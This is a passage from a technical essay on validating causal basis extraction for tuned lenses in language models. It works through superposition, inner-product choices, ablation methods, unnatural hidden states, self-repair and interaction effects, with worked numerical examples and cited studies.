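Causal basis extraction could borrow these steps, since whitening needs only the covariance of the hidden states, not labels. One practical risk is that an oblique projection, unlike a perpendicular one, can lengthen a vector. In early experiments that applied LEACE at every layer, the hidden states of some models grew until the output was no longer a number. The researchers fixed this by blending in some of the perpendicular projection when the total variance would otherwise have increased.

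### What right angles impose

Whitening changes which directions count as perpendicular. It doesn't remove the requirement that they be perpendicular, and that requirement has costs of its own.

The most obvious limitation is that a space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 mutually perpendicular vectors, while a network can store far more features than that if only a few are active at a time. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most *k* features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough to store *m* features so that a linear probe can recover each one to within a small error. For a fixed *k*, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

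Their proof distinguishes a feature's *representation vector* from its *probe vector*, which people often treat as the same vector. The representation vector is what the feature adds to the hidden state, and the probe vector is what one multiplies the hidden state by to read the feature back. Accurate reading requires each probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features, though the representation vectors themselves may lie close together.

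For example, suppose a text about cats adds (1, 0) to the hidden state and a happy text adds (0.6, 0.8). The probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) read the two features exactly, although the representation vectors are only 53° apart. Causal basis extraction instead measures the component along a single vector **v** and subtracts along the same **v**. If the mean is zero, ablating (1, 0) deletes the whole first coordinate, including the 0.6 that a happy text added. A later layer that reads the cat feature with (1, −0.75) then gets −0.6 from every happy text, with or without a cat. Because the basis vectors must be perpendicular, at least one of the representation vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) must be missing from the list.

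With more features than dimensions, the list can be arbitrary as well as incomplete. For example, three independent features, each with variance 1, could have representation vectors at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane. The output is one of three words, each about equally likely, and the logit of each word is 0.2 times the component of the hidden state along the corresponding vector. Because the vectors are evenly spaced, the hidden state has variance 1.5 and the response is 0.02 in every direction. Every unit vector in the plane therefore has the same influence, 0.015 nats.

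No single direction has the most influence here, so a search for the maximum will return whichever direction its starting point and sampling noise favour, followed by the one perpendicular to it. Even if the first vector lands exactly on the feature at 0°, the second must lie at 90°, midway between the lines of the two remaining features and 30° from each. The search would then output two vectors of equal influence, neither obviously wrong, even though the network has three variables.

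Small trained networks do form such triangles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained models to store more features than they had dimensions and found the features arranged in regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra. They thought there was a good chance that these regular shapes were partly specific to their toy model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) supports their caution, reporting that the shapes change with the training objective and that correlated data can produce clusters or cycles instead. It also cites language models that represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, for which no single direction would be the right answer.

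Ties can also occur without crowding. If two independent features lie on perpendicular axes and have equal variance and equal effect on the output, every direction between them gets the same score as they do. PCA has the same weakness when two variances are equal. Near-ties are almost as troublesome, because a slightly different sample can rotate the resulting directions by a large angle while barely changing their scores.

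### Perpendicular by which measure?

Two vectors are perpendicular when their inner product is zero. The inner product used so far is the usual one, but there are many others. Dividing *x* by 3 in the earlier example was equivalent to choosing a different inner product.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training gives no reason to prefer the usual inner product. A language model computes each word's logit as the inner product of the final hidden state with that word's unembedding vector. Multiplying the hidden states by any invertible matrix and applying the compensating change to the unembedding vectors leaves every probability the same, but vectors that were perpendicular generally no longer are. Training depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, so it provides no basis for choosing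 between the two versions.

How much this matters depends on what we mean by a linear representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. A right angle between two directions is a fact about the network if only representations related by a rotation count as the same, but not if those related by any invertible matrix do.

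Park, Choe and Veitch propose choosing the inner product by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as the language of a word (French or English) and its gender (male or female) can: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A *causal inner product* is one under which separable concepts are perpendicular. With some assumptions, they derive a usable form for the unembedding vectors,

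⟨**x**, **y**⟩ = **x**ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ **y**

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary, each word counted once.

For hidden states, the matching inner product uses Cov(γ) itself, which is closely related to influence. Ignoring the final LayerNorm, **v**ᵀCov(γ)**v** is the variance of the logit changes produced by a push along **v**, with every word weighted equally. The response factor is the same variance with each word weighted by its probability. Two hidden-state directions are perpendicular under the Cov(γ) inner product when the logit changes they produce are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. This is a better sign that they affect the output differently than an ordinary right angle is.

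In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The usual inner product did better than the researchers expected, but it made the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlap heavily with many concepts that should be separable from it. The causal inner product isn't unique, because requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular leaves as many free parameters as there are dimensions. The researchers set them all to 1 because they had no principle for choosing the values.

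Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that no fixed inner product can be enough. They start from the KL divergence between softmax outputs and show that the geometry it induces isn't flat. In an image-and-text model, they took the point halfway between the vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog". A picture of a black-and-white dog was more probable there than at either vector, which could not happen if moving halfway averaged the two outputs. The matrix G in the influence formula also depends on the current probabilities, so two directions can affect the output independently in one context and have overlapping effects in another.

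A high influence score therefore shows only that, on this sample, replacing the component along this vector with its average changes the output by this much. It doesn't show that the vector is one of the network's own variables, and ten high scores don't show that there are ten variables behind them. A user could rule out some errors by running the search both in the original coordinates and after whitening, and distrusting directions that change between runs. The tilted pair in the two-coordinate example would fail this test. The test wouldn't help with the triangle, because its variance is already equal in every direction and whitening leaves it unchanged. The two runs might disagree because of the tie, or agree because they started from the same place, and neither result would reveal the three features.

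## Do the extracted directions matter to the network itself?

Causal basis extraction on a tuned lens finds only candidates for directions that influence the model's output, because the model's remaining layers may not use them.

If the film-review network had no noise, *b* would be an exact copy of *a*, and every hidden state would be (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The model's output would still depend only on *a*, but a lens that read *b* instead would reproduce every one of the model's predictions. A researcher could not distinguish this lens from one that read *a* by their training performance, and would have to change the hidden state and compare the lens's output with the model's.

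Belrose and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. One compares how much the lens and the model change when a direction is removed, and the other tests whether they change in the same way.

### Ablating the lens's directions in the model

In the first experiment, they ran a random sample of texts through Pythia 410M and stored the hidden states at one layer. They then mean-ablated each direction in that layer's causal basis at every position and ran the remaining layers. To score each direction's influence on the model, they calculated the KL divergence between the model's normal and altered outputs, averaged over positions. Each direction already had a score for its influence on the lens.

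At layer 18, about three quarters of the way up the network, the two scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. A Spearman correlation compares only the rankings, not the sizes of the scores. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Belrose and colleagues also looked for directions with a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model, and found none. Such a direction would mean that the lens relied on something the model did not use.

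The scores agreed less well for weak directions. Even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the trend line is nearly flat among the weak directions and climbs among the strong ones. Belrose and colleagues describe the model as somewhat more "causally sensitive" than the lens. One likely reason is that attention lets small changes at earlier words accumulate in each of the model's predictions, whereas the lens reads each position separately.

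The figure of 0.89 is for layer 18 only. An appendix plots the same comparison for the other layers of Pythia 410M. The test is fairly easy to pass at layer 18 because the lens only has to approximate the last few layers. At an early layer, it has to approximate most of the network with a single matrix and an offset, so there are more ways for the lens and the network to differ.

### Do they change in the same way?

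Ablating a direction can change the model's output and the lens's output by the same amount but in different ways. For example, it might shift probability from "Paris" to "Rome" in the model's output and from "Paris" to "London" in the lens's, with identical KL divergences. Belrose and colleagues therefore also measured *stimulus-response alignment*. The stimulus is the change that an edit to the hidden state causes in the lens's output, and the response is the change that the same edit causes in the model's output.

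To compare two changes, one first needs a way to subtract one probability distribution from another. They subtract in log space:

**p**_new − **p**_old = softmax( log **p**_new − log **p**_old )

Halving a token's probability then counts as the same step whether it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.02 to 0.01. This comes from a branch of statistics called Aitchison geometry, which treats probability distributions as vectors. The inner product of two such vectors is

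⟨**p**, **q**⟩ = Σ wᵢ · log( pᵢ / g(**p**) ) · log( qᵢ / g(**q**) )

where g is the weighted geometric mean of a distribution's entries. The weights wᵢ are the probabilities that the model gave each token before the edit, so rare tokens count for little. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors gives a similarity between −1 and 1, and the alignment is the average of this similarity.

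Dividing by the geometric mean is the same as subtracting the average in log space, so the similarity is a correlation coefficient between two lists of logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. The squared length of the response is the variance that appeared in the small-change formula for influence.

In this example, the vocabulary has three words. The lens starts from slightly different probabilities than the model and might react in either of two ways.

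| | Paris | Rome | London | Divergence (bits) | Similarity to the model's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | | |
| Model after | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Lens before | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | | |
| Lens after, moving towards Rome | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Lens after, moving towards London | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

In base-2 logarithms, the model's three changes are −1, +1 and 0. Their average, with weights 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, is −0.25, and subtracting it gives −0.75, 1.25 and 0.25. For the lens that moves towards Rome, the changes are −0.585, 1 and 0, which become −0.54, 1.04 and 0.04 after subtracting their weighted average. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and taking the weighted sum gives 0.532. Their weighted lengths are 0.829 and 0.648, so the similarity is 0.532 / (0.829 × 0.648), or 0.99.

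Both versions of the lens change by 0.15 bits, so the influence scores could not distinguish them. The similarity does, but the lens that moves towards the wrong city still gets 0.53, because it lowers the probability of "Paris", as the model does, and "Paris" carries half the weight. A positive alignment is therefore easy to get, since many edits will lower the probability of whatever both outputs favoured before, and that alone would push the score above zero.

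Belrose and colleagues ran this experiment on Pythia 160M, a smaller model than the one in the influence comparison. At each layer, they edited the hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions of the causal basis, all at once. They replaced these components with those from a different, randomly chosen text instead of with the mean, a method they call resampling ablation. The model itself produced the replacement values, so the edited hidden state should be fairly similar to what the later layers normally receive. They edited one token at a time and averaged the similarities over tokens, so this experiment avoids the accumulation that complicates the influence scores.

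Alignment was higher at later layers, which the paper describes as unsurprising. It was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. This modestly supports the tuned lens, but the source of the advantage is unclear because each lens supplied its own ten directions as well as its own output. The tuned lens may respond more like the model does, or the effects of its ten directions may be easier to match.

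### How much of the agreement comes from variance?

The correlation of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two scores were bound to agree to some extent. By the small-change formula, a direction's influence depends on both the variance along it and the response to a small push. The lens and the model respond differently, but they read the same hidden states, so the variance is the same for both. A direction with a large variance will therefore tend to score high on both.

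How far can this go? Take four directions with very unequal variances, and suppose that the model responds most strongly where the lens responds least. Leaving out the factor of one half, the scores are:

| Variance | Lens response | Model response | Influence on lens | Influence on model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 200 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

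The directions are in the same order in both columns of influence but in opposite orders in the two columns of responses, so the Spearman correlations are 1 and −1 respectively. Influences can therefore be perfectly correlated even when the order of the directions by their effect per unit of movement is reversed.

This example is contrived. For a less extreme one, suppose that the variance and the two responses are unrelated to one another and that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. The rank correlation would then be 0.89 if the logarithm of the variance were spread about three times as widely as the logarithm of each response. That is a wide spread, though hidden states do have very unequal variances. In practice the responses of a well-trained lens and its model are surely related, so variance need not explain the whole correlation. To work out how much it explains, one would need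 the variance along each direction as well as the two influence scores.

*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a similar problem with a different measurement, in which a lens can do well on rank-based scores simply by predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces. The lens's shared bias term had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. After the researchers discarded small values, the tested lens came out ahead at seven of eleven layers, but its top predictions included only nine different tokens.

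I think the absence of directions that matter to the lens but not to the model is better evidence than the correlation. If the lens depended strongly on a direction that the model did not, the search would tend to find it.

Even so, a wrong lens would not necessarily show up there. In the film-review network without noise, the model reads *a* and the lens reads the copy *b*. The first direction that the search returns lies at 67.5°, between the two axes but closer to *b*, because moving both coordinates at once lets the ablation push *b* past zero. Its influence on the lens is 0.73 bits, but the ablation also halves *a*, which changes the model's output by 0.10 bits. The remaining direction has an influence of 0.01 bits on the lens and again 0.10 bits on the model. The lens's top direction therefore has a noticeable effect on the model, even though the lens and the model have no dependence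 in common. The lens can be recognized as wrong because the two directions affect the model equally, while their effects on the lens differ by a factor of about 60.

The experiment at layer 18 therefore makes it unlikely that the tuned lens depends heavily on information unrelated to what the model uses. It is weaker evidence that the lens and the model depend on the same variables, because the tested directions mix correlated variables together.

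### Directions that the lens misses

The experiment tested only directions found by searching on the lens. The comparison can reveal directions that influence the lens's output but not the model's, though it was not designed to find directions that influence only the model's output.

A complete causal basis spans the whole hidden state space, but a direction that does not affect the lens can be split among many low-ranked basis vectors. Suppose a direction **u** has a large effect on the model and makes an equal angle with 100 of those vectors. Each vector then has a component of only 0.1 along **u**. If variation along **u** is unrelated to variation in other directions, ablating any one of the 100 vectors removes just 1% of the variation along **u**. The model's strong dependence on **u** would appear as 100 weak ones, and somebody who kept only the top ten basis vectors would miss it.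 Some of the model's sensitivity to directions that barely affect the lens could come from such dependences, though changes accumulating through attention would look much the same.

There is evidence that a lens can fail to show an answer the model has already computed. In a forum comment, the interpretability researcher Joshua Batson describes patching experiments on a model that was working out three-digit answers. He replaced the residual stream with one taken from prompts that had a different answer. When he patched at layer 20, the model rarely gave that other answer. The probability that it did rose over layers 22 to 24 and had levelled off by layer 24, so by then the patched state was enough to determine the answer. The logit lens had barely begun to show the answer at that layer. Batson adds that a change of basis might reveal it earlier. The tuned lens learns a change of basis, so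 it might have done better here.

The obvious remedy is to reverse the original experiment by running the search on the rest of the model and testing the resulting directions on the lens. This would take more compute. A direction with a large influence on the model but a small one on the lens would be one that the original search missed.

### A later test on GPT-2

Li and Janson came closest to a replication in 2024, when they compared the tuned lens with their own lens on GPT-2 models. Their lens keeps the model's later feed-forward blocks and replaces the output of each later attention block, at the last position in the text, with a constant chosen to minimize the resulting error. It predicts the model's output better than the tuned lens. On GPT-2 XL, its average error falls below 0.01 at around layer 35, while the tuned lens's error doesn't fall that low even at the last layer.

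Li and Janson measured both of the properties that Belrose and colleagues had proposed, but they replaced the original search, which they call "expensive and unstable". They multiplied the translator's matrix by the square root of the covariance of the hidden states and took the singular vectors of the product. This is close to the whitened version of the search, but it leaves out the unembedding matrix and the softmax, so it ranks directions by how far they move the lens's estimate of the final hidden state. The directions are generally not perpendicular once converted back to the original coordinates.

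Their lens scored significantly better than the tuned lens on both properties at every layer. This was also true when they ablated random directions drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the hidden states, and when they added a random amount to the hidden state along such a direction, using the same scale for every direction.

The last variant removes the shared factor, because the size of the push no longer depends on how much the hidden state varies along the direction. If the directions then rank alike by their effect on the lens and on the model, the two must respond to them alike. The random directions also help with a problem in the earlier comparison of lenses, because they aren't chosen using either lens. These experiments show that the tuned lens follows the model less closely than another lens can. They don't show whether the original search would again give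 a correlation near 0.89, on GPT-2 or any other model.

### What a stronger validation would include

Belrose and colleagues did not compare their extracted directions with random ones or with those found by PCA. Another experiment in the same paper shows why such a comparison matters. They used the logit lens and the tuned lens to turn parts of the model's weights into lists of words, then scored how well the words in each list belonged together. The tuned lens scored higher than the logit lens on the model's weights, but also on randomly generated matrices. They point out that without the random matrices, the improvement would have looked far larger than it was.

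For causal basis extraction, the simplest baseline, directions drawn uniformly at random, would be too easy to beat. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, nearly all random directions have about average variance, so the extracted directions could have more influence just because their variance is higher. Li and Janson instead drew directions from the covariance of the hidden states, which favours directions along which the states vary a lot. In a model like Pythia 12B, where two dimensions dominate the variance, most of these draws would point in nearly the same few directions. A fairer method would pair each extracted direction with a random one of equal variance. If the extracted directions still had much more influence on the model than their partners, variance wouldn't explain the difference. If the partners' two influences also had a correlation close to 0.89, the original correlation would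 be little evidence about the search.

The alignment experiment needs its own baseline. For the same token, one could compare how the lens's output changes after an edit to its top ten directions with how the model's output changes after an edit to ten other directions. Any similarity would come from the general tendency of edits to lower the probability of the most likely word. Only similarity above this baseline would count as evidence that the lens and the model respond alike to edits of these particular directions.

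A negative control can rule out another kind of error, in which the intervention disturbs the model in some general way. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) includes one. The researchers looked for a direction linked to capitulation in eight models and ablated it in models where it had passed an earlier check. They also ablated a direction that had failed the check, because if this changed behaviour too, the effect could not be attributed to a specific mechanism. In causal basis extraction, the lowest-ranked directions partly serve as a negative control. Even these shift the model's output by 0.002 bits, which gives a rough idea of the background effect.

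The same paper asks each question in five episodes and resamples whole questions when it computes confidence intervals, because five answers to one question are not independent. Words in the same passage are not independent either, so a confidence interval for an influence score should come from resampling whole passages. Belrose and colleagues ran their search on a batch of 131,072 tokens, which would be just 64 passages at the length they used to train the lens.

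To test whether the ranking depends on those passages, one could extract the directions from one sample of text and compute both influences on another, ideally including a different kind of writing. Repeating the search from different starting points would show how much the results depend on the optimiser. Directions with nearly equal influence are unstable, so it makes sense to compare the spaces that the top ten directions span as well as the individual directions.

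The type of ablation should vary as well. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways in which ablation experiments differ and finds, in three published case studies, that the results are highly sensitive to such details. It notes that "mean ablation" is an incomplete description until one says which dataset supplies the mean. Canby and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, found that interventions meant to erase a property remove it far less completely than interventions that replace it with a different value. Their finding concerns properties that a researcher has named in advance, so it doesn't carry over directly to unlabelled directions, but it is still a reason to repeat the influence comparison with resampled values, which Belrose and colleagues used only for alignment.

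The quality of the lens may matter too. *Exploring Tuned Lenses via Subspace Ablations*, an unfinished personal project, split the space that a tuned lens maps into by how strongly the unembedding matrix stretches each direction. With well-trained lenses, ablating the strongly stretched directions changed predictions much more than ablating the others. With lenses trained on a small amount of text, the difference disappeared. This is thin evidence, but it is easy to test further by training several lenses for the same model and comparing their causal bases.

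Finally, the experiments should cover larger models. Belrose and colleagues trained tuned lenses for models of up to 20 billion parameters, but the two causal experiments used models with 410 million and 160 million. Li and Janson's largest model, GPT-2 XL, has about 1.5 billion. Because a full search takes so much compute, a test on a large model would probably have to be limited to the first few dozen directions at a few layers, compared with matched random directions.

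## How does it compare with ablating parts of a network?

Ordinary ablation tests parts chosen in advance, such as neurons, attention heads or whole layers, one at a time. Causal basis extraction also measures how much an ablation changes the output, but uses this as the score in a search over all directions in the hidden state, so it can find directions that no one had thought to test. It is also more vulnerable to the flaws of ablation, because the search favors directions whose scores are inflated.

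An attention head can write along many directions in the residual stream, and many heads can write along the same direction. Ablating a direction at layer 18 removes what every earlier layer has written along it, but doesn't show which heads wrote it. Ablating the heads one by one can show this, but only if removing a single head has a visible effect.

### Two coordinates that hold the same value

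Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state, h₁ and h₂, both equal z, which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. The network answers "yes" with probability sigmoid(10(h₁ + h₂)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds into a probability. The log-odds are always +20 or −20, so the network is practically certain of every answer.

Mean ablation sets h₁ to 0. When z is +1, the log-odds fall from 20 to 10, but the probability of "yes" is still 0.99995. The divergence is 0.00007 bits, and ablating h₂ gives the same figure. Someone who tested one coordinate at a time would conclude that the output depends on neither, even though it is determined entirely by h₁ and h₂.

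The result changes as the ablated direction turns from the first axis towards the second:

| Angle from the first axis | Log-odds after ablation (z = +1) | Influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (h₁ alone) | 10 | 0.00007 |
| 30° | 1.3 | 0.34 |
| 45° (the diagonal) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90° (h₂ alone) | 10 | 0.00007 |
| 135° | 20 | 0 |

Ablating the diagonal removes both copies of z and leaves the network predicting even odds. A search that finds the maximum describes the network correctly, returning the diagonal first, with an influence of 1 bit, and then the direction at 135°, with no influence.

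Ablating h₁ and h₂ together would also have given 1 bit. With two coordinates, that takes only one extra test, but the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small form 294,528 pairs and about 75 million triples. The copies also need not lie along coordinate axes. The search avoids testing every combination by following the slope of the influence score. It could still fail here, because the influence rises by only about 0.001 bits per radian near the first axis, and an optimiser set to stop at slopes that small would stop there.

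The example also shows why the edit has to be large. The formula for small changes predicts an effect of less than a millionth of a bit for the diagonal, because the intact output is so close to certainty that a small edit barely changes it.

### What to put in place of the removed value

Every ablation replaces a value inside the network with another. Li and Janson compared the usual replacement values on GPT-2 small. The last column gives the damage from each for the median attention head or feed-forward block, as a multiple of the damage from the least harmful constant.

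| Ablation | Replacement value | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9.0 |
| Resampled | the part's value on a randomly chosen input | 5.6 |
| Mean | the part's average over the dataset | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual | the part's value on the same prompt with other names | 1.1 |
| Optimal | the constant that does least damage | 1 |

Zero ablation does badly when a component acts as a constant bias, the case that led Belrose and colleagues to use the mean instead.

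Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale that shows how far off zero can be. They take two matched inputs that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false one. If m is the midpoint of the component's two values and Δ is the second value minus the first, then replacing the first value with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves a component's original value in place, 0 replaces it with the midpoint of the two inputs' values, and −1 replaces it with the value from the other input. If a component is 49 on one input and 51 on the other, replacing it with 50 gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of 50 on the first input and −50 on the second. Zero ablation therefore amplifies the signal fiftyfold on the first input, and both amplifies and reverses it on the second, rather than erasing the difference between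 them.

The mean is safer but not neutral for every pair of inputs. If two other inputs have values of 50.8 and 51, replacing 50.8 with the overall mean of 50 gives a dose of 9, because the two values are so close. Ahmad and colleagues point out that whether the replacement is zero, the mean or a resampled value, the dose depends on the data and isn't chosen by the experimenter.

Resampling has another weakness, which appears in the network with two copies of z. Half the time, a resampled h₁ has the wrong sign and cancels h₂, so the network outputs even odds. The average divergence is therefore 0.5 bits, thousands of times what mean ablation gave. By Li and Janson's definition, nearly all of this is spoofing, since replacing h₁ with the constant 0 removes the same information and causes almost no divergence.

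But resampling did show that the network uses h₁, which mean ablation almost completely hid. The optimal constant is also 0 here, so optimal ablation would hide it too. Optimal ablation measures how well the network could perform without a part, and a network can perform well without a part that it uses. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the part's information is unused, while a high score is strong evidence that it is used. Counterfactual values require someone to design an edited prompt for each task, and because that prompt still shares most of its words with the original, the replacement can leak information about the input.

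### Hidden states that never occur naturally

In the network with two copies of z, every input produces the hidden state (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Ablation can produce states that no input does. Mean-ablating h₁ produces (0, 1) or (0, −1), resampling it can produce (−1, 1), and ablating the diagonal produces (0, 0).

Unnatural states are hard to avoid. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping one coordinate between natural states will eventually produce unnatural ones, unless the natural states fill a box lined up with the axes. For example, if they fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

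Grant and colleagues consider such a state harmless for most purposes if its unnatural features don't affect the later computation. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a state has four values, (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄). The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Three units each compute a weighted sum of these values and output it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the outputs add up to a positive number, the state is classified as A. The third unit's weighted sum is h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never positive on a natural state.

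Adding the average difference between the classes to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers A, as intended. But the first two units output zero, and the answer comes entirely from the third, which the network does not use to recognise a natural A.

Ablation can do the same thing in this network. The third coordinate is also constant, at 1 on every input, and setting it to zero activates the third unit on both A states. Mean ablation does not change that coordinate. But mean-ablating the first coordinate, whose average is 0.25, turns (0, 1, 1, 0) into (0.25, 1, 1, 0), which also activates the third unit.

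In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could activate after an intervention. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had produced the expected answer only because of a planted pathway. Measuring how far the edited hidden state was from its nearest natural neighbour didn't help identify these interventions. On a task about gendered pronouns, the interventions that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than those that didn't.

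One test for out-of-range activity forces later neurons back into the range they have on natural inputs and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. The test worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes from one kind of optimised intervention on a grammar task depended on it, so the problem may be more common in some larger models.

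Liu and Chen also found that optimised interventions often work through hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of the successful interventions got most of their effect from those pathways. The same problem could arise in causal basis extraction, which also optimises an intervention and whose score counts any change in the output, whatever pathway produces it. Mean ablation limits this risk because the search chooses only the direction of the edit, and the distance to the mean fixes its size.

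### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with damage.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation for single attention heads in Pythia-1B, measured over a million tokens. The repair was incomplete, so ablating a head still changed the logits by a small but noticeable amount. Repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention or feed-forward block to compensate for them. The final LayerNorm can account for some of this. Because it rescales the hidden state, removing one contribution usually makes the remaining ones larger.

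When part of a network is removed, other parts can compensate, and this self-repair can hide most of the removed part's effect. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 small must name the person who receives an object. Three attention heads help copy the right name to the output, and the right name's logit normally exceeds the wrong one's by 2.57. Removing all three heads lowered this margin by only 0.28, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

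They also prove that a completely dormant backup head can look identical to an irrelevant head in any measurement of single heads in the intact model. So they ablate each of the remaining heads twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

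Ahmad and colleagues think the parts that compensate for an ablation oppose the signal all along, rather than switching on in response to damage. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron subtracts half of whatever the head adds, so that together they add 1.5. Ablating the head removes its 3, but the neuron then has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by only 1.5. The neuron follows the same rule before and after the ablation, but it looks as if a backup had repaired half the damage.

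To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually adjusted the signal in these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. If a direction were a backup that switched on, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. In 68 cases the contribution changed roughly in a straight line with the signal, and 52 of those directions worked against the signal. The researchers had picked directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so these figures don't show how common such opposing directions are in general. They also tested only this one kind of judgement in the larger models.

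Gong and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew gradually as the researchers removed more of the main heads.

Self-repair cannot affect a search on the tuned lens, which has no later layers. In the model, later layers can reduce a direction's influence by restoring what an ablation removed. A direction that they fully restored would have a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. Belrose and colleagues found no such direction at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, but only the last quarter of the network comes after that layer and could make repairs. A search that measured influence through the rest of the model, starting from an early layer, would be more exposed to self-repair and could rank an important direction too low.

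### Why separate effects do not add up

Single ablations would give a complete account of a network if their effects could simply be added. The *interaction* between two parts A and B measures how far this fails:

interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

The interaction between the two copies of z is almost the full 1 bit, because each copy masks the effect of ablating the other. The size of the interaction also depends on how we measure the output. There is no interaction in log-odds, because ablating either copy lowers them from 20 to 10 and ablating both lowers them to 0. With log-odds instead of KL divergence, single ablations would have revealed both coordinates.

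Cancellation has the opposite effect. Suppose the network has the same two coordinates but answers "yes" with probability sigmoid(10(h₁ − h₂)). Since h₁ and h₂ are always equal, this probability is 1/2 on every input. Mean-ablating either coordinate removes the cancellation and makes the network nearly certain of one answer, a divergence of about 6.2 bits from its original output, while ablating both leaves the output unchanged.

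Searching over directions doesn't help here. The two axes have the highest influence of any direction in the plane, so causal basis extraction would return both, with 6.2 bits each, even though the network's output never varies. The diagonal, which would show that the two signals cancel, has zero influence.

Real models show both patterns. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on the name task and replaced the outputs of attention heads with their outputs on a prompt that repeats no name. Replacing the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as the circuit for this task lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75 logits, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise this preference by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs have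 been replaced.

They also re-examined the backup heads and found two things that ranking heads by their separate effects could not have revealed. Three of the heads had about the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were present, so "backup" may be the wrong label for them. A fourth switched from harming the task to helping it once the main heads were removed.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that the interaction between a part and the rest of the network depends on how far the change of input moves the part, how far it moves everything else, and how strongly the later computation curves. If the later computation is linear, the interaction disappears. It is also small when the two prompts are very similar, which may explain why some earlier experiments found almost none.

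Whole layers interact too. Pythia 6.9B still works if almost any single layer after the first is removed, but it would not work if all of them were removed at once.

Causal basis extraction tests each direction alone, so its scores don't show how the directions it returns interact. A user could measure some of these interactions by ablating the top directions in pairs. Ten directions make only 45 pairs, which is little work compared with the search.

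### More influential than which random directions?

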